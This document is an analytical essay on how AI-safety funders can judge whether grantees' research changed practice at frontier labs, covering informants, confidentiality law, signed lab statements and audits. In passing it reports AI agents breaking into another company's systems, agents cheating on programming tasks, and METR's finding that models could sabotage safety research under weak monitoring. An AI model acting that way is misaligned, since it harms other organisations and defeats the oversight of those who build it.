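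### People who refuse

Project leaders in the Australian trial approached ten people who had used their research. Six gave an interview, one sent a short statement, and three declined, but Kalucy and colleagues did not learn why. People with less at stake are also less likely to reply. *The impact on healthcare, policy and practice from 36 multi-project research programmes* also lists a British study in which 83% of lead researchers answered a survey about their projects, compared with 44% of the potential users of three projects in maternity care.

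Refusals can also remove one side of an argument. Many participants in *Big Picture AI Safety* criticised MIRI, a historically influential safety organisation, but nobody from MIRI was available to take part.

Suppose a funder contacts 20 people at a lab, eight agree to talk, and six of those eight say that their team uses a grantee's method. That is 75% of the people interviewed, but the figure for all 20 could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the other 12 use the method, to 90%, if all of them do. The interviews alone can't narrow that range, and people who have never heard of the grantee probably have the least reason to accept an invitation that mentions her.

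That is another reason to keep her name out of the invitation. The funder should also finalize the list of 20 before contacting anybody, publish the number of refusals, and send a single one-minute question to those who refuse.

Promising anonymity gets some people to talk but limits what the funder can report. The Oxfam evaluators had only one contact in the German finance ministry, so they couldn't describe the ministry's view without exposing that person. Some lab safety teams are probably small enough to pose the same problem. A funder may have to write that "one of three labs" adopted a method, and accept that readers can't find out which one.

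### What staff are allowed to say

Two kinds of agreement restrict what lab staff can say. Non-disparagement clauses, like the one in Google DeepMind's contracts, forbid only criticism. Confidentiality agreements cover the company's private information even when it is flattering, so an engineer who reveals that a grantee's memo improved an unpublished test may be breaking one.

The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements was about non-disparagement. After Vox reported on the terms that May, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and that the provision allowing it to do so should not have been in its documents. Within days, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the obligation was mutual.

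Most former OpenAI employees can say that the company was careless about outside advice, but they still can't describe the internal test that the advice concerned, because OpenAI did not release them from their duty of confidentiality. For a funder tracing influence, that duty is a bigger obstacle than a ban on criticism would be.

Whistleblower laws don't remove this obstacle either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

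A funder is not on that list, and revealing who suggested a test doesn't qualify, just as it doesn't under OpenAI's own policy on raising concerns. Lawmakers override a company's secrecy when keeping the secret could hurt people, and hiding who suggested a test rarely hurts anyone. However, if a lab ignored an outside warning about a catastrophic risk, an employee could report the danger to the attorney general, though not to the funder, and mention who had warned the company.

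Public pressure on the labs also focuses on whistleblowing. In the company survey in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), 16 of the 34 questions are about whistleblowing policies.

An interviewer can more safely ask about changes that the lab has already made public, such as a new scoring rule in a system card. The origin of the rule may still be confidential, so the interviewer should say at the start that declining to answer is fine. The funder could also ask the lab for permission, but its lawyers will probably want to see the questions first, and if the grantee's name is in them, staff may hear it before the interview. As a compromise suggested by the bellwether method, the funder can send the lab the general topics and the open questions, and agree in advance that staff may refuse any follow-up.

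## Informants inside labs

An informant can tell a funder what a lab is doing over months or years, whereas an interview study asks each person to recall events only once. The funder can also judge her reliability by comparing her reports with what later becomes public. She might mention in March that a team is trying out a grantee's monitoring method, and in June that the team has given up on it. Citations and job records would not reveal the abandoned trial.

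Nobody appears to have published a study of how accurately informants inside labs report the influence of research. Funders rely on them anyway, usually without using that term.

### How funders already hear things

Some information about what labs use is passed on in casual conversation, such as over lunch at a shared office. In 2023 Redwood Research ran Constellation, an office of about 30,000 square feet that housed staff from Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and several safety nonprofits. Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for its use of the space. A grantmaker who worked there could learn, without requesting a report, that a lab team had tried a grantee's method. Such information takes little effort to get and arrives early, but it comes mainly from people who fit in at that office.

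Other funders choose decision-makers partly for the people they know. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses recommenders, outsiders who assess applications and help decide who gets money. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender three times, explains that the donor Jaan Tallinn created the fund largely so that other people would make these decisions. Tallinn didn't want to worry that everyone he talked to was trying to raise money from him. That should make his conversations more honest, but applicants now have a reason to impress the recommenders instead.

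Recommenders are also short of time. Mowshowitz put in well over the required hours in 2024 and 2025 and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application. He advises donors, especially those who work at AI labs, to compare notes with people they trust instead of each doing all the research alone.

Manifund lets some lab employees give away other donors' money. It gives budgets to "regrantors", part-time grantmakers it values for their taste, spare time and the good proposals that reach them through their contacts. Its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and many of its best regrantors over the years have worked at labs. A lab employee can see whether her colleagues use a tool she funded. But they may use it because she recommended it, and she would naturally like to think her grant was a good one.

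### A seat on OpenAI's board

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from the partnership than from the funding itself, because it hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance. It also disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to the sister of one of them.

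A director can ask for documents that no engineer would show an outsider. But directors owe a duty to their organisation, so they can't pass on what they learn just because it would help a funder judge some other grant. They also hear mainly what managers choose to tell them, so they are unlikely to know who suggested a change to a sabotage test. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who became an OpenAI director in 2021, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

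A board seat is therefore better for learning about large decisions, such as whether a lab has a safety team, than for tracing a particular idea. It also makes the funder a participant. If OpenAI adopted a policy that Karnofsky had argued for in a board meeting, he could have described the argument well but would have had trouble judging how much it mattered.

### MIRI's decision not to publish

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) called this the most extreme reaction Axios had yet seen. MIRI wasn't a frontier lab, but its donors now had to judge work they couldn't read, the same problem funders have with labs.

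MIRI's director, Nate Soares, gave several reasons for keeping research private. Ideas that help people align AI might also help them build more powerful AI, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones will. Researchers who worried about this were holding back, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Soares also thought that half-formed ideas would be little use to outsiders and that explaining them would slow the research down.

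Small donors kept giving to MIRI. According to MIRI (2018), 345 of them gave $946,981 in the fundraiser that accompanied the change, well above the first target of $500,000 but short of the second, $1.2 million. They might have given more or less if MIRI had remained open about its research.

One donor, who published a long review of AI safety charities every year, found MIRI's secrecy policy very awkward. If donors refused to pay for secret research, they would encourage people to publish dangerous ideas for money. If they paid, any group could claim that its best work was secret. The silence might mean that MIRI had produced nothing worth publishing, or that its researchers enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. The reviewer's most practical suggestion was for major donors to read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones. The reviewer noted that MIRI had not disclosed any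 such arrangement.

A year later the same reviewer pointed out that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless work. A reader objected that MIRI's research had received little outside scrutiny even when it was open. But the reader recalled that Open Philanthropy, the biggest donor, had thought poorly of the work until MIRI published a paper on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and agreed that this paper had led to a substantial grant.

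The two also disagreed about MIRI's admission that its progress in 2019 had been slower than it expected. The reader found the admission a mildly reassuring sign of honesty. The reviewer gave it little weight, because organisations differ more in how they promote themselves than in how well they are doing.

MIRI's leaders eventually lost hope in the research directions they had been most optimistic about. Mowshowitz reports that by 2025 the organisation was mainly campaigning for an international agreement to halt AI progress. The failure doesn't prove the sceptics right, since ambitious research done openly often fails too. But most donors had to wait for MIRI to tell them. A donor with a trusted reader inside MIRI might have noticed earlier.

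### Redwood Research and its main funder

Open Philanthropy had roughly that kind of access to Redwood Research. By March 2023 Redwood had received about $21 million, of which $20 million came from Open Philanthropy and about a third was for running Constellation. That month a pseudonymous group published a long critique of Redwood, saying it had never written up a significant fraction of its research. Open Philanthropy could already learn about Redwood's plans and current thinking through close contact with its staff and board, so Redwood had little incentive to make its work understandable to other evaluators.

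The critics worried that the same closeness might bias Open Philanthropy's judgement. One of its two chief executives sat on Redwood's small board. Another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with another grantmaker there.

Access and independence are hard to combine because people show unpublished work to those they know and like. Some of the critique's reviewers had also seen unpublished research by Redwood, and the critics concluded that it was generally weaker than Redwood's published work. An ordinary donor couldn't check either that verdict or Open Philanthropy's.

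Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, replied publicly that he shared many of the concerns. He agreed that Redwood was producing too little research, which he blamed partly on growing too quickly. But he denied that Redwood had failed to understand earlier research before starting its first big project, and he thought the critics had picked the wrong piece of work as its best. He was moderately optimistic about where Redwood was heading. A commenter was surprised that he hadn't responded to the point about conflicts of interest.

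Thomas's reply includes some evidence in favour of insiders. He wrote that Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both of Open Philanthropy, had warned him several times about growing before Redwood knew clearly what research it wanted to produce. Their closeness to Redwood hadn't stopped them from seeing its main weakness or mentioning it. Thomas expanded anyway, which he now called an unforced error.

Another commenter argued that it is normal and responsible for a large funder to take board seats, and that investors in the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had drawn criticism for not doing so. That is a good defence of board seats as supervision, but it doesn't make a director a neutral judge of the organisation's achievements. A funder giving $10 million could afford to have someone with no ties to the grantee read the same unpublished work and write down an opinion before hearing the director's.

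### A confidential success at an unnamed lab

Most donors have no such access and must rely on someone who does. Mowshowitz recommends the Effective Institutions Project, a group that works on AI governance and advises donors. He kept the details confidential on request, but confirmed from private information that the group had "helped improve safety practices at a major AI lab".

Crediting this success to the Secure AI Project confuses two entries in the review. The project campaigns for AI developers to have public safety and security protocols. Mowshowitz has worked with it and praises its attention to detail, but he says only that "they've got results". He doesn't mention a lab or anything confidential.

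The sentence about the Effective Institutions Project leaves out nearly everything a funder would want to know, including which lab and practice it refers to, whether the lab would have changed the practice anyway, and whether the private information came from the lab or from the organisation asking for money. Still, Mowshowitz put his reputation behind a fairly specific claim, and he is willing to criticise organisations he recommends.

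Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that the group helped improve a lab's safety practices. She thinks Mowshowitz would write such a sentence 60% of the time if this were true and 15% of the time if it weren't, perhaps because the group had exaggerated to him. The sentence is four times as likely if the claim is true, so her estimate rises to 63%.

She might then find the same claim in the previous year's edition, *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024). The wording is identical, so Mowshowitz probably just kept the text, and she should keep her estimate at about 63%. If she counted it as a second confirmation, she would multiply the odds by four again and reach 87%. The earlier edition does show that the success dates from 2024 or before, which matters if she is deciding whether to fund next year's work.

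The donor could ask Mowshowitz whether anyone at the lab confirmed the story, whether the Effective Institutions Project chose that person, whether he saw a document, and whether he asked if the lab had already been planning the change. He can answer these questions without giving the secret away. For a large donation, she could also ask the group to show its evidence to a second person she trusts. For a small one this isn't worth anyone's time, and Mowshowitz advises small donors to check only as much as the decision deserves.

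### Six informants who know each other

Funders are often more confident in a claim when several people tell them the same thing. Suppose a funder asks six lab employees what percentage of their lab's safety tests draw on outside research, and each answer is typically wrong by 20 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the high and low guesses partly cancel out when the funder averages them, and the average is typically wrong by only about 8 points (20 ÷ √6).

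But if the six are friends who have heard the same stories, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, r, which is 0 if one person's error says nothing about another's and 1 if everybody makes the same error. The value of n informants, measured in independent ones, is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from comparing variances, where a variance is the square of the typical error. If each informant's error has variance v, the error in the average of n informants has variance (v ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r). With k independent informants, it would be v ÷ k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of informants.

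If the errors of any two informants have a correlation of 0.5, six informants provide as much information as 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent ones. Their average is typically wrong by about 15 points, compared with 8 if their errors were independent.

| Informants | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 | Worth if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
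| 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

If the correlation between informants is 0.5, any number of them provides less evidence than two independent informants. Two people who barely know each other (r = 0.1) provide slightly more evidence than six from the same circle (r = 0.5).

Nobody has measured this correlation among lab staff, but there are reasons to think it is high. More than ten people told Redwood's critics that they felt pressure to conform or defer at Constellation, for example in conversations over lunch. The critics thought people there felt they had to behave as they imagined funders and senior leaders wanted. If a respected grantmaker says at lunch that a nonprofit transformed a lab's testing, several people may repeat it, and she may later hear her own opinion back and take it as confirmation.

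Even public endorsements can come from the same person. Manifund lists Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, among the four regrantors who gave the interpretability group Timaeus its initial $143,000 in 2023. Mowshowitz recommends Timaeus partly because Hubinger advises it and partly because Hubinger and two other researchers praise it highly. A donor might count the early grant, the adviser and the praise as three separate good signs, although all three reflect Hubinger's opinion, which is well informed.

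The easiest remedy is to ask every informant how they know. If four of the six heard the story from the same engineer, the funder has at most three sources. The funder should also approach people from different teams and offices, and collect their answers before they can talk to each other. To get a rough idea of how correlated their errors are, it can include some questions whose answers it already knows and see how often informants make the same mistakes.

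### Estimating what neither informant mentions

Two informants can also help a funder estimate how much influence it hasn't heard about. The method comes from ecology, where researchers catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many of them turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two informants separately list every occasion in the past year when outside research changed something at their lab. One lists 12 events, the other lists 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The second informant has therefore noticed 4 of the first one's 12 events, or a third. If he notices a third of all such events, his 10 are a third of the total:

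estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Between them the informants named 18 different events (12 + 10 − 4), so about 12 more are on neither list.

This works only if events on one list are no more likely than other events to appear on the second list. Informants who share a social circle don't meet this condition, because they hear about the same widely discussed events and miss the same obscure ones. In the invented example below, 60 events happened, but people talked about only 20 of them.

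| | Events that happened | On the first list | On the second list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much discussed | 20 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Hardly discussed | 40 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All events | 60 | 12 | 10 | 4 |

The funder sees only the two lists and their overlap, which are the same as before, so it again estimates 30 events. The true number is 60, so 42 events are missing instead of 12. Gossip inflates the overlap, which lowers the estimated total.

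Applied separately to the much-discussed events, the formula gives the right answer, 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. For the other events, it divides by zero. The method therefore fails for quiet influence, which the funder most wants to count. An example is an engineer who reads a grantee's paper alone and changes a script.

Other problems push the estimate up. Informants on teams that rarely meet may have few events in common even if the total is small. A funder may also fail to realise that "the new scoring rule" on one list is "the repeated-runs change" on the other. With so few events, one matching error changes the estimate a lot: an overlap of 3 instead of 4 would raise it from 30 to 40, and an overlap of 5 would lower it to 24. False stories also inflate the estimate. If two events on each list never happened, and none of these are among the 4 in common, the estimate should be 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20.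 A funder whose informants are friends can treat 30 as a rough minimum, but only after checking that the events are real and correctly matched.

### Trade secrets and the risk to informants

Confidentiality agreements bind employees, but the funder can also be liable under trade-secret law. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue someone who acquires a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came by improper means, which include persuading an employee to break a duty of secrecy. A foundation takes a bigger legal risk if it phones the same engineer every month to ask about unreleased models than if it hears a remark at a party.

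Trade secret law protects information only if it is valuable because others don't have it and the company has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The name of the person who suggested a test probably has little commercial value, while a technique that stops agents from cheating on programming tasks may have a great deal. A funder can reduce the risk of receiving trade secrets by asking whose idea it was and whether anything changed, and by telling informants not to explain how the method works.

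The informant has much more to lose than the funder. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He says the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. A funder looking for traces of outside influence would want to know about exchanges like this.

A funder can expose an informant by accident. If only five people knew that a team had tried a grantee's method, and the funder doubles the grant a week later, the lab may guess that one of them talked. A court could also order the funder to hand over its notes. The funder should keep informants' names out of those notes and never repeat a detail that only a few people could have known. Paying informants is a bad idea because it gives them a reason to exaggerate and makes the funder look as if it is buying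 secrets.

### When a funder's money depends on a lab

Many people who judge safety research also own a stake in the companies that might use it. Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, as did Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving. Lab employees often hold shares in their employer. Manifund has begun asking regrantors who work at labs to pay for part of their own grant budgets.

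The sums are about to grow. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. A 1% fall in the share price would reduce the value of the company's pledge by about $750 million, more than Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025.

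*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public as planned. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood, which OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Redwood runs partly on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

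A funder tracing influence may not hear bad news, because nobody in the chain wants to report it. An informant who holds Anthropic shares would like the company to look careful. A grantee who hopes for donations from Anthropic's newly rich employees has a reason to say they listened to her. A foundation that holds Anthropic shares would welcome both reports.

Such testimony is still useful despite the bias. If a shareholder says her employer adopted a grantee's idea, the funder should discount the claim somewhat, because she might have said so even if it weren't true. If she says her employer ignored the idea, she is speaking against her own interest, and the funder should give her statement more weight than the same complaint from an employee of a rival lab. The funder can apply this rule only if it asks informants what they own. It should also publish its own holdings, so that others can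 decide how far to trust its claims of success.

### Inside information

Anthropic's listing also makes private conversations with its staff riskier. American law forbids people to trade on important non-public information in breach of a duty. It can also punish an insider who, for personal benefit, passes such information to someone who trades on it. Giving the information to a friend as a gift can count as a personal benefit. The law doesn't generally forbid a funder to hear confidential news about a listed company. These rules also applied before the listing, but Anthropic's shares were much harder to sell quickly then.

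Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably care about it. Who thought of running a test forty times would rarely qualify. But suppose an informant at Anthropic says that the lab has postponed its next model by two months because the model failed a sabotage test designed by a grantee. This would be some of the best evidence of influence a funder could get, because the test changed a major decision, but it could also move the share price. A foundation that sold Anthropic shares the next day, even just to pay its grants, would face serious questions about insider trading.

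A large foundation can separate the staff who talk to informants from those who manage its investments, or fix a schedule for selling shares before it hears anything. An individual donor with Anthropic shares does both jobs himself, so he may have to choose between questioning informants and being free to sell. The safest course for either is to ask about a model only after the lab has released it and published its system card. But the funder then hears about a failed test or an abandoned method months late, which removes much of the advantage of having an informant.

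## Signed statements from labs

A lab could sign a statement that a grantee's memo changed one of its tests. The funder would then have something it could show its donors, and no informant would have to take a legal risk by leaking the information. Frontier labs don't appear to issue such statements routinely. The best guides to their likely value are a British system for assessing university research and the recent work of outside evaluators at Anthropic.

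### Who signs, and who gets to read it

In a private letter to the funder, a lab can name an unreleased model or an internal test because only a few people will read the letter. But that also means hardly anyone could spot a mistake. An engineer who knows that the test changed for some other reason will never see the letter.

A lab's own staff can contradict a public endorsement. But the communications team will probably influence the wording, and may reduce it to a remark that the grantee's research has been invaluable, which nobody could prove wrong.

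A named employee can be more precise, especially if she ran the test herself. Her signed statement is stronger evidence than the same recollection in an interview, because she has had time to look up the dates. The statement counts as a lab attestation only if she has the authority to make it. A team leader can vouch for a change in his team's procedure, but probably not for the reason the company postponed a model.

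The lab can also show its records to an outsider, who tells the funder whether they support the claim. Mowshowitz did something similar when he vouched for the Effective Institutions Project's success at an unnamed lab, although he didn't say whether he had seen any records. The funder gets less detail this way, but it doesn't have to rely only on the lab's word.

### Britain's experience with testimonials

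Britain has collected signed statements of this kind on a large scale. Its four public funding bodies for higher education use the Research Excellence Framework (REF) to assess university research and decide how to divide block grants. In the latest completed round, REF 2021, universities submitted impact case studies, each describing how particular research had changed something outside academia. Expert panels in 34 subject areas judged each impact's "reach" (the extent and diversity of its beneficiaries) and "significance" (how much had changed).

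In REF 2021, a company that had used a piece of research could support a case study about it with a testimonial. The organisers wanted testimonials to be factual and, if possible, signed and on headed paper. The writer was supposed to identify the researchers and their publications, explain what they had contributed, and describe what changed and when. The writer was also supposed to state whether the research was the main piece of evidence behind the change or one of many, which would be very useful for an AI funder to know.

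The REF 2021 rules let each case study cite up to ten corroborating sources and give contact details for up to five people, so that assessors could check the claims. Universities that chose not to upload their evidence had to keep it ready for an audit. Fast Track Impact (2019), which advises researchers on impact, thought it better to mix testimonials with other evidence than to submit ten testimonials.

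King's College London's *REF 2021 Impact Case Study Guidance* explains that the REF also let universities submit confidential, commercially sensitive or security-sensitive material if the company concerned agreed. All panel members had a duty of confidentiality. According to Sheffield Hallam University, a panel's chair could also bar particular members from a commercially sensitive case study or show them only a redacted version. The submitting university supplied a redacted copy for publication, and the REF team destroyed the confidential parts once it no longer needed them. Fast Track Impact's *Everything you need to know about the final REF2021 guidance on impact* says case studies were to identify people who gave testimonials by their organisation and role.

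A funder could copy most of this by letting two staff members read a lab's letter, keeping the letter away from anyone who manages the funder's shares in AI companies, and publishing a version without the model's name.

Universities submitted 6,781 case studies to REF 2021, and its public database had 6,361 of them by June 2022. The difference of 420, about 6%, roughly indicates how many they withheld completely. The database includes others with parts removed. Most universities didn't use the option to keep case studies secret, but many case studies concern museums, hospitals or government policy, where there is less to hide than at an AI lab. Publication also lets outsiders study the whole collection, as in RAND Europe's *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies* (2023).

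Manville and colleagues, who evaluated the 2014 round, estimated that universities had spent about £55 million preparing their impact material, or around £7,500 on a typical case study. At that price, documenting 200 grants would cost £1.5 million, which a funder as large as Coefficient Giving could afford. Staff time at the lab would be harder to get, because only a few people there know enough to write a given letter, and they are busy testing models.

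There is much less evidence on whether the testimonials were accurate. Nobody seems to have compared a sample of them with the records of the companies that wrote them, and the procedure left room for bias. The organisers advised writers to begin by discussing the researchers' contribution and its impact with the researchers themselves. An engineer who has just heard a grantee's version of events will find it harder to recall her own. Writers also sent their testimonials to the researchers, so a university could submit only the enthusiastic ones.

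### Why a lab would sign, and why it wouldn't

A lab gives up almost nothing by praising a grantee's work in general terms, and calling the work valuable doesn't commit the lab to keep using it. Such praise pleases researchers the lab may want to hire and suggests to funders and regulators that the lab listens to outsiders.

Labs fill in forms for outsiders when they have something to gain. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) offered companies a chance to "showcase additional information" about their safety practices to the experts reviewing them, and Anthropic was among those that responded. But a company answering such a survey has no reason to volunteer which advice it ignored.

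A more precise statement is riskier for a lab to sign because it reveals more about the lab's work. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives two reasons for keeping safeguards private: the details could help people misuse a model, or help competitors. The same reasons keep safety research unpublished. Even a sentence saying that a lab runs each sabotage test forty times reveals something about how it checks its models.

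The lab's lawyers will also have objections. If the lab confirms that an outsider pointed out a flaw in a safety test on 3 March, someone harmed by the model in April can ask why the lab hadn't fixed the test by then. The lawyers may also worry that the outsider will later want payment or a share of a patent. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may keep training data private partly to defend themselves against copyright claims, and lawyers with that concern will probably want to keep memos private too.

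A lab may also hesitate to sign because of how the statement assigns credit. An engineer who spent two months getting the new test to work may dislike reading that somebody else's memo was responsible, and her manager would not want to lose her over it. Once the lab has signed one statement, other grantees will ask for their own, and the lab will have to spend time on each request or explain why it is turning some down.

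In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers at AI companies read one another's system cards and risk reports for practical help, but that these usually lack enough detail. Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, now works on METR's investigations of AI companies. If she is right, a public statement explaining how a grantee's idea changed a test could spread the idea to other companies, but the lab that signed it would bear the burden and get little in return.

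If funders renewed grants based on signed letters from labs, labs would gain some control over who gets funded, and grantees would have a reason to be agreeable. This would favour friendly advisers over critics, so a funder should never make a letter a condition of renewal.

### What a signature is worth

Suppose a grantee claims that her work changed a lab's test, and her funder thinks there is a 20% chance that this is true. Suppose also that the lab would be 90% likely to sign a letter of general praise if the claim is true and 60% likely if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a signed letter would raise the funder's estimate from 20% to about 27%. If the lab would be 50% likely to sign a dated statement naming the changed practice when the claim is true and 10% likely when it is false, the ratio is 5, and the signed statement alone would raise the estimate from 20% to about 56%.

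The numbers are invented, but a signed statement that gives a procedure and a date should nearly always be stronger evidence than praise, because colleagues could notice if those details were false. The lab will also sign fewer such statements, even when the claims are true, so a funder who counts signatures will be tempted to ask for praise instead.

With the same numbers, a refusal to sign the dated statement has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and lowers the estimate from 20% to 12%. A refusal to give even general praise would lower it to 6%. This assumes that the lab considers each request on its merits, but its lawyers may turn everyone down.

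Suppose there is a 70% chance that they do. The chance of getting a signature falls by the same proportion whether the claim is true or false, so a signature is as strong evidence as before. The chance that the lab refuses to sign the dated statement is now 0.85 if the claim is true (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) and 0.97 if it is false (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9). The ratio is about 0.88, so a refusal barely changes the funder's mind.

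| What the funder requests | Estimate if the lab signs | Estimate if a lab that considers each request refuses | Estimate if a lab that probably turns everyone down refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General praise | 27% | 6% | 18% |
| A dated statement naming the changed practice | 56% | 12% | 18% |

The funder can tell which kind of refusal it received by asking whether the lab signs such statements for anyone. If the lab signed for three other grantees in the same month, its refusal is a stronger reason to doubt the claim than if it never signs them.

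Selective testimony does more damage than refusals. Suppose the grantee asks ten employees for a dated statement and forwards only the best reply. If each employee decides independently, with a 50% chance of signing if her claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, the chance that at least one signs is 99.9% if the claim is true and 65% if it is false. The letter she forwards then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, the same as general praise. Colleagues don't decide independently, so the loss is probably smaller, but the funder should still ask how many people she approached, because one signature and nine refusals could count against her.

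### A statement worth signing

Cotra complains that AI companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. A form with specific questions would help prevent the same problem in statements about influence. The form below uses the REF's main questions and adds several about other possible explanations for the change. The answers are for a version of the memo example in which the lab later traced the idea to its source.

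| Field | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Signatory and source of knowledge | Leader of the agent-testing team; approved the change and has reread the change log |
| Outside work | Four-page memo on repeated test runs, dated 2 February, by a named grantee |
| How it reached the lab | Email to an employee on 2 February; he mentioned the point to the test engineer on 9 February |
| Practice before and after | One run per scenario until 1 March; since then, forty runs, with the worst result reported |
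| Importance | Main reason for the change; staff had also complained about inconsistent scores |
| What would have happened otherwise | Nobody had proposed repeated runs; the September review would probably have found the problem |
| Current use | Still in use on 1 December |
| Records | Change log, one email and the February test results; an auditor may inspect them |
| Requests and ties | The funder requested the statement and lab staff drafted it; the signatory doesn't know the grantee |
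| Omissions | The model's name and the test scenarios |

The question about what would have happened otherwise is the hardest to answer, and labs may leave it blank, but even a rough answer helps. If the September review would have found the problem anyway, the memo brought the change forward by about six months, which is a smaller achievement than readers would infer from the rest of the form.

The source of knowledge matters because no single employee in the original example knew the whole story. The engineer and the grantee's friend could each sign only for the part they knew. The statement has an entry on current use because a lab may try a method, praise it and drop it a month later.

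The funder should send the form itself, without the grantee's account of events. Better still, it could begin with an open question, as in an interview, such as which outside work most changed the lab's safety tests that year. The Future of Life Institute could add that question to its survey so that every funder could use the same answer from each lab.

Timing may be easier to negotiate than content. A lab that can't discuss an unreleased model could fill out the form before the release, while people remember, and hand it over afterward.

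### Could an auditor check it?

Even a well-designed form contains only what the lab chose to write. An auditor with access to the change log and staff emails could compare the date of the grantee's memo with the earliest sign of the same idea in the lab's files. If engineers were already discussing repeated runs in January, a memo sent in February didn't introduce the idea.

An auditor could also help when both sides have secrets. Bucknall and colleagues describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which the developer and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. For example, a lab won't want a grantee to read its change log, and a grantee who designs tests may not want the lab to see all her questions, in case it trains a model on them. The auditor could compare the log and the questions in confidence and report only whether they match.

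The auditor's access would then determine how much the funder could rely on the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. An audit at that level would probably miss who first proposed a test, because that is a fact about the company's history.

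AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the organisation more broadly. They want auditors to have access to governance records and staff interviews in proportion to the level of assurance, and an auditor would need those materials to trace an idea. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. A funder tracing influence can probably do without that assurance, because few labs would forge a change log to please a nonprofit, and labs are much more likely to forget or omit things.

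### What reviewers have seen inside Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an omission can matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards.

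The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that these examples led them to think that two of the ways a model could sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld.

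A statement about influence could mislead without containing a false sentence. A lab might truthfully write that it adopted a grantee's monitoring method in March but omit that the method missed most of the bad behaviour in April. Someone who had seen the lab's internal record would notice the omission.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions during its checks. Two weeks later METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings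 depended on the redacted parts. A funder should want the same right for anyone who checks a statement about influence.

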